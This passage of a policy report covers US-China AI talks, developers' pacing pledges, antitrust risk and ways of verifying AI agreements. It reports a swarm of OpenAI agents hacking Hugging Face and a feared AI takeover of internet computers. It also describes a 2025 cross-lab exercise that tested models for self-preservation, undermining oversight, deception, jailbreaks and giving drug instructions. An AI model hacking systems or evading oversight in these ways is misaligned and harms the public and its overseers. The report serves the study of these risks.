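The incident channel is the most practical promise the two governments have made. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. A prompt and truthful alert would serve both governments, and each has some reason to send one whatever the other does. But a government that sends an alert admits a failure and perhaps reveals what its models can do, so it might soon stop if it never received alerts from the other side.

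EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that it is not public who would staff the proposed US-China alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Earlier hotlines have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher, who notes that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because a developer will usually know that a model is out of control before its government does.

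Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but it is unclear whether a session took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor Trump's and Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session or any result, such as a shared test or a definition of a serious incident.

The United States and China might struggle to carry out a testing agreement even if they signed one. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models only with developers' consent, and it cannot block a release. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies use a classified benchmark to judge whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities, and developers may volunteer up to 30 days of access before release. The US therefore could not promise China the results for every frontier model, because it has no power to obtain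 them all, and it could hardly explain a result without revealing the benchmark. China also has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

### What the Shenzhen understanding covers

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi said that both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view, and the passage does not mention military operations. The promise about military operations comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. China has not published a matching version, so if it later launched a military operation without human approval, it could say that it had never accepted Bessent's wording.

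Bessent also gave more than one version. According to The Straits Times, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He then said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. If a general approves an attack on an air base and software then chooses 300 targets there without further approval, the attack satisfies the last version because a person launched it. The first version would require someone to be involved in all 300 choices. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need 100 minutes, and an enemy whose software chose its own targets could finish in a fraction of that time.

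Neither government has said which operations count as major. They could define them by the number of weapons, the expected deaths or whether the target lies in another nuclear power's territory, but these tests would give different answers. An AI agent that shut down a city's electricity, for example, might kill few people directly and involve no weapon. Both navies also have guns that can fire at incoming missiles without an officer approving each shot. A promise about "any military decision" might cover those guns, which neither navy is likely to give up.

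"Involvement" is just as open to interpretation. The person could choose the targets, approve a list drawn up by a machine, or watch and be able to intervene. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined them narrowly, listing as one characteristic that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. If China still holds this view, it might consider a person who can switch the weapon off to be sufficiently involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in a VOA interview that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

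Compliance with even a precise promise would be hard to verify. A missile looks the same on radar whether an officer or a program launched it. A military could build a system that waits for approval, show it to foreign visitors, and later remove that step with a software update. The military's logs might prove who approved a strike, but they would also reveal how its command system works. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in older arms control. An unusually fast response might suggest that no person was involved, but a plan that someone approved days earlier could be carried out just as fast.

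Reciprocity can do little in these conditions, because neither side can punish a breach it never discovers. The promise also applies mainly in war, so years of peace would give neither side any evidence about the other's conduct. A commander who suspected that enemy machines were acting without human approval would have a reason to drop that requirement too, and no way to learn that the suspicion was wrong. Each side will probably keep the promise as long as it fears its own machines' mistakes more than it fears being slow.

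On 20 November Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The trade truce

The US and Chinese governments both say they want a relationship based on "reciprocity". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers the May summit, uses the phrase "fairness and reciprocity", and Chinese statements add "respect". These terms are broad and describe the relationship as a whole, but in trade the two sides have practised a much more exact kind of reciprocity.

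The truce followed a series of retaliatory trade measures. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the next day. At Busan, the two sides agreed to suspend their new export controls and, until 10 November 2026, some of the tariffs they had imposed earlier.

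The two governments described even this bargain differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and to end retaliation against American chipmakers. China said it was suspending the controls. A government can readily reinstate suspended controls, so the other side still has a reason to comply.

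Over the following year, some of the concessions proved less valuable than they had appeared. The United States allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, or some 750,000 in all. But part of the revenue had to go to the US government, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, where the Chinese feared that someone might tamper with them. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Chinese shipments of rare earths were also still far below pre-trade-war levels, according to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*.

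Such shortfalls can be measured but are hard to classify, because a slow licence may reflect policy, paperwork or weak demand. In September the White House said that both governments were still working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Despite the shortfalls, the two sides extended the truce, but only by two months, to 10 January 2027. A short term limits what either side can gain by cheating before the next review, but it also gives each a regular opportunity to demand more.

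On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. The new restrictions aimed to stop Chinese companies from renting the best American chips, which they could not buy, in data centres abroad. They followed a scandal over alleged Chinese spying that had led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. Beijing calls the allegations groundless. On 17 November China threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

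Washington could argue that it had kept its word, because it had agreed at Busan to suspend one named rule and the new restrictions closed a different route. From Beijing's perspective, the United States had taken back part of the truce's value. World trade law lets a country complain that a partner has undermined a concession without breaking any rule. The truce has no such procedure, so China could either accept the loss or retaliate. It had a ready way to retaliate, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi instead hugged Trump at the airport, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips.

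The truce has survived so far because of conditions that the AI understandings lack. Washington publishes its rules and customs officers count shipments, so most breaches would be visible, and either side could respond before losing anything decisive. The truce's weakness is that it limits only listed measures, while the rivalry continues through unlisted ones. An AI agreement that capped large training runs would similarly leave developers free to improve their models by other methods.

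Analysts disagree about whether to link the truce to AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want chip controls kept out of the AI talks and oppose offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue. Linking the two subjects would give each government something to withhold if the other broke an AI promise. It would also let disputes over semiconductors disrupt the AI talks, as happened in Geneva. The two are partly linked for now, because the September AI session took place within the trade negotiations, but the dispute over chips did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting.

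### An agreement between allies

The United States has gone further with Britain than with China. In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to work together on testing, and later that year they put this into practice by jointly testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around release. The two governments already share intelligence and have little reason to fear each other's inspectors.

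In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It called for the two institutes to develop common methods for evaluating AI models and to exchange staff. The text was not legally binding and was to take effect only alongside progress on a separate trade deal.

Three months later The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended it. American officials were unhappy with British food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, but they had not accused Britain of failing to test a model or share a result. Washington stopped cooperating on technology to gain leverage over trade, much as it stopped prisoner exchanges in 1863 over the treatment of soldiers whom the cartel had never mentioned. But the trade condition was in the text from the start, so Britain had accepted the risk.

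In 2026, Britain's institute was still testing American developers' models under arrangements with the companies. Technical work can evidently continue through a political dispute when it does not depend on the political agreement. But that September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, which shows that these arrangements are also vulnerable to political pressure.

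### How much Washington and Beijing could promise

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend modest expectations. They think government experts should meet regularly to share methods for testing models and reducing narrowly defined risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side tests or restrains its models for its own reasons, not only because the other does, and tells the other about the precautions it takes.

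This proposal does without reciprocal compliance, which suits some risks well. If better testing in China stops criminals from using a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, the United States benefits from having shared its methods even if it gets nothing back. Nobody can breach an agreement that has no conditions, so a false alarm cannot destroy it. But each side does only what it would have done alone, so parallel action would not produce a pause or any other limit that makes a government give up its lead.

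*China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on incident reports, model evaluation and adversarial testing, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. Cai would also limit the talks to high-risk subjects and open global AI governance to developing countries.

Cai's objection has a practical basis. Bessent said in May that the United States would "put in U.S. best practices and U.S. values" and roll them out to the world. Whoever writes a test decides what counts as dangerous, and a Chinese developer could not dispute a failing mark on a classified American benchmark. CAISI is the natural American partner for a technical exchange, but it has published critical assessments of Chinese models, which makes it an awkward one. The quarrel over Soviet test yields lasted so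 long partly because each side had its own measurements. Jointly written tests would answer the objection, though agreeing on them would take longer than exchanging existing tests.

Others doubt that the two governments will limit capability at all. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the same dilemma for companies and countries, in which competition keeps each from slowing down. Reddy thinks incident alerts are the most feasible step, followed by common testing methods. A third option is to allow only users who prove their identity to use models with strong hacking abilities. That would be a deployment limit, and outsiders could partly check it by trying to sign up. It would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, which include most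 leading Chinese models, though Reddy notes that Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has a more ambitious goal. He would seek "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him but disagree. In Fearon's model, unequal terms may be the only enforceable ones when one side is stronger. But the two sides would have to agree on which is stronger and by how much. Bessent says that the Chinese are "substantially behind". The Fudan researchers cite Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. A government that believes this figure has little reason to accept the larger share of the limits.

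## What AI developers have promised one another

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, something Washington and Beijing have only discussed. The two companies agreed to the tests in the early summer of 2025, and both published their findings on 27 August.

### The 2025 exchange of tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily loosened some safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

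Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used simulated situations to test whether OpenAI's models would flatter users, report wrongdoing, try to preserve themselves or help someone do harm. They also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. Overall, they judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

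OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), invented facts or behaved deceptively. Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for invented facts, it declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

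Neither company risked much, because paying customers could already use all of these models, so the testers learned nothing about a rival's unreleased work. Each did risk embarrassment, since the other would publish the weaknesses it found. They published on the same day so that neither could read the other's report and then hold back its own.

The exchange also continued despite a commercial dispute. On 1 August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests, and the companies published their reports four weeks later. Similarly, Morrow found that wartime enemies who broke one rule often kept following others.

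The companies called the exercise a pilot, but they do not seem to have published a second round. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5, before the results appeared, so the results were soon out of date. A developer worried about a rival's hidden lead would also want to test models before their release. By late 2026 both companies were giving outside evaluators access to their internal work instead.

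### Promises that depend on a rival

A more ambitious scheme dates from 2023. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that one developer's failed test should stop work at all of them:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies the others.
3. The others pause related work too.
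4. They study the danger and put precautions in place.
5. Each resumes once it meets an agreed safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions. One relies on public pressure, one on a contract, one on a single auditor for all the developers, and one on law. They saw antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

The scheme removes one reason to hide a bad result, since a developer that reports one does not fall behind. But a developer far behind the leader would lose little from a general pause, so it might report a doubtful failure to stop the leader. The single auditor would reduce this risk, because developers would no longer grade their own tests.

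The conditional clauses that companies have since written into their safety policies work in the opposite direction, letting a developer do less if a rival does less. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Under a footnote added in 2024, if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

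On 24 February 2026 Anthropic went further with version 3 of the policy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reason, which was that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

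OpenAI has had a similar clause since it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must announce the change. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

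These clauses resemble tit-for-tat, but they are poor deterrents. In an arms agreement, a country that answers a breach takes away the offender's advantage. A developer that loosens its safeguards may win back some customers from its careless rival, but most of the added danger falls on the public. The rival has also broken no promise, because it never made one. A single reckless developer could therefore release every company with such a clause from part of its policy. OpenAI's version at least requires the company to keep its safeguards above the offender's level.

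Anthropic announced the change itself, which makes it more like a withdrawal than a secret breach. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, gives the company credit for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But he also argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that dropping them made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the revision at Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments in the first place.

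Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By June 2026 the company had also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. The newsletter argued that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. By making the pledge, Anthropic did signal that it would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, which is useful in a stag hunt. But the pledge is a weak basis for an agreement, because a single holdout can prevent it from taking effect.

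### Amodei's essay and the replies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei also feared that a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable and no better aligned, could take over many of the internet's computers within 6 to 12 months.

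Amodei thought the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. But Amodei considers today's models a rich source of evidence, so an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like an employee's.
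- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two steps depend on other people.

Three competitors answered the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation of the plan, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman's promise about evaluators was the clearest of the three replies, and none of them named a speed, a date or a model that the company would hold back.

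OpenAI had already slowed down, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did, because an accident had changed its own estimate of the danger. After that accident, the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of that month after its researchers raised safety concerns.

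Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This was consistent with the essay, in which Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But the releases show that a developer has to change very little to be "pacing" when nobody has defined a rate.

### The delay, the 14-day rule and OpenAI's answer

Anthropic announced more specific measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legislation to slow development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if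 its safety work was still unsatisfactory in January. No incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt.

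UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security during the pause, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay.

The 14-day rule currently slows Anthropic's research only slightly. If a new model let its researchers work 30 percent faster than the old one, waiting 14 days would lose about four days of work at the old pace. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lose 18 to 27 days. If a later model made the researchers five times as fast, the 14-day wait would lose 56 days. The rule therefore restrains Anthropic most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is also when Anthropic would gain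 most by ignoring it.

OpenAI published its answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise over time, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promises to publish its own figures.

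OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

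| Pledge | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders see whether the developer keeps it? | What the developer gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down | Yes, on all of them | Nothing to see unless every rival agrees | Nothing unless every rival agrees |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic | Partly, through the evaluators' reports | Some secrecy |
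| OpenAI's training pause in September | No | Not directly | Some weeks of progress |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | No | Not directly | Part of six weeks' progress |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | No | Not directly | Little now, more if AI speeds up research |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | No | Yes | Sales of the newest models |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | OpenAI wants rivals to adopt them too | Not until someone sets a threshold | Nothing yet, apart from publishing a sensitive measure |

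The pledges that took effect immediately were unconditional, so none of them is an example of reciprocal compliance. They may still lead to it, because a developer that can see its rival slowing down has less to fear from slowing down too.

### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when pre-training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same problem, since the company decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge this but did not say that one does.

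Anthropic had already disclosed the delay before 30 November. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new base model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches sees this as a sign that the company repackaged a business risk as safety leadership. But the disclosure is also the best public evidence that the delay is real, because a company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

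Critics also doubt that the delay cost much. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of a low cost because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry's leader set the pace.

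Anthropic answers the criticism partly by pointing to its record. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also accepts much of the criticism, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and presents the voluntary measures as a first step towards a law that would bind everyone.

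The delay fits Anthropic's February policy, which, as Time described it, calls for the company to slow down if it leads and sees a serious risk. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leading firm can gain by slowing down alone when the danger is great enough. The pledge would be harder to keep if OpenAI or Google overtook Anthropic before January.

Amodei has another explanation of how restraint can spread without a bargain. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. The effect would be strongest when Anthropic leads. Altman's promise on evaluators, made within a day, fits this explanation, but Altman may instead have wanted to look at least as careful as a rival after the Hugging Face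 attack.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies. Mowshowitz also objects that a company has to race on capability to pull others upwards, which speeds up the race it wants to slow.

### Why a mutual promise is legally riskier

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement, so the section does not apply, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. If they follow, the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly still requires a plaintiff to allege more than similar behaviour. But if one company announces that it will slow down if its rival does, and the rival replies that it will,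 a court could treat the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

Under antitrust law, an agreement to slow research can count as a restraint of trade, just as an agreement to raise prices can. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case in which it had accused American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a way for competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm adds that existing exemptions give only partial protection. For example, companies can register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the damages they might owe. But the act generally does not protect terms that restrict members' other research, such as a promise to slow down.

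A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence based on the idea that competition itself is harmful. AI developers could argue that they are limiting a dangerous product and would still compete in other ways, but no court has ruled on that argument for AI.

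Rivals who want to rely on each other need to state their conditions, confirm that they accept them and check that everyone complies. Each step is evidence of an agreement, which makes reciprocal commitments easier to sue over. A company that delays unconditionally takes less legal risk but has no assurance that anyone else will slow down.

### *Buist v. Anthropic* and the waiver

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want to represent a class of consumers and are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

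The plaintiffs argue that the companies made their agreement "in public", with Amodei's essay as the proposal and the replies as the acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss some safety matters, and wrote that it would help if the US government would "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Altman replied on 13 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. Soon afterwards Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

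This account lacks any agreed limit. Altman supported pacing in general and promised to admit evaluators, which does not slow anyone by itself, and Musk's answer was only three words long. The plaintiffs would have an easier case if the companies had agreed on a number of months or a size of training run, which a working pacing agreement would also need. They will also have to show that consumers lost something, and the value of a better model that was never built is hard to estimate.

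No ruling in the case seems to be public yet. Even an unsuccessful suit could lead lawyers to advise developers not to reply to one another's proposals.

The waiver has few supporters in Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

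According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, in October the companies were asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging". That exemption is broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and the difference gives the critics some support.

Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks the debate exaggerates the antitrust obstacle because companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of legal protection and government oversight. This argument is most convincing for shared tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in 2025 without a waiver and without either promising to hold back a product. It is less convincing for joint limits on speed, for which Amodei wanted the waiver.

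A law would remove most of the problem, because companies that slow down to comply with it are not making a bargain with each other. They may also lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims. Amodei wrote in September that regulation was the most effective method of pacing because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes this passage and objects that only large, established companies could afford the rules. With a law, the companies would no longer need to trust one another, but Congress would have to pass it, and on 30 November Amodei named no bill or sponsor.

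### When the Pentagon reopened its terms

Governments and developers also make agreements with each other, and a dispute over military use shows how one can fail after the stakes change. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policies prohibited domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without human control.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its revised safety policy, Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in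 California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related order.

Neither side accused the other of breaking the contract. Anthropic's two conditions had stayed the same, but the department had come to want more freedom over a tool its forces already used, and it preferred the chance to replace the old terms to keeping them.

The department could also replace the supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Users and employees criticized the agreement, and within days OpenAI renegotiated it to bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The original terms had begun to damage OpenAI's reputation, which gave it a reason to seek changes. The department had just driven away another supplier, so it had a reason to agree.

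A developer's main sanction against a government is to stop supplying it, which is less effective if a rival will take over the work. If OpenAI and Anthropic had promised each other in advance to refuse the same uses, the department would have had fewer alternatives. But competitors who jointly refuse to sell on certain terms can violate the Sherman Act.

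## What can be checked, and what could follow a breach

Anthropic's rivals have to take its word that it has put off pre-training. Two governments would have the same difficulty, and a government can hide things much better than a company. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want checks that make a breach vastly harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long, though they think weaker checks could help in combination. They also estimate how feasible each mechanism is and how soon it could be ready. For example, they think a registry of each AI chip's owner and location is highly feasible within a year.

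Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how to combine such mechanisms so that one makes up for another's failure. They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Each country would declare, in confidence, its large clusters of AI chips and what it did with them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

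1. The country really did the work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no large hidden clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the weakest of the four. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government would build a hidden cluster.

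### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers, each of which could in principle establish all four points by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which models the chips trained or ran, and on what data | A state may not trust chips that its rival supplied | Some chips have them, but probably not secure enough |
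| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware | Designs and test software |
| Power and heat sensors, plus re-running of declared work | Computing that the declarations left out | Small jobs fit within the margin of error | Needs new methods and devices |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that an employee knows about | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Could start soon |
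| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

The on-chip layer relies on two features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software, which could make the chip sign a record of every job it runs. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Together they would give inspectors the most exact information, because with every other layer inspectors have to infer from outside what the chips did. But chip makers put speed before security, and outside researchers have repeatedly broken such protections. Many flaws cannot be fixed after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips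 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

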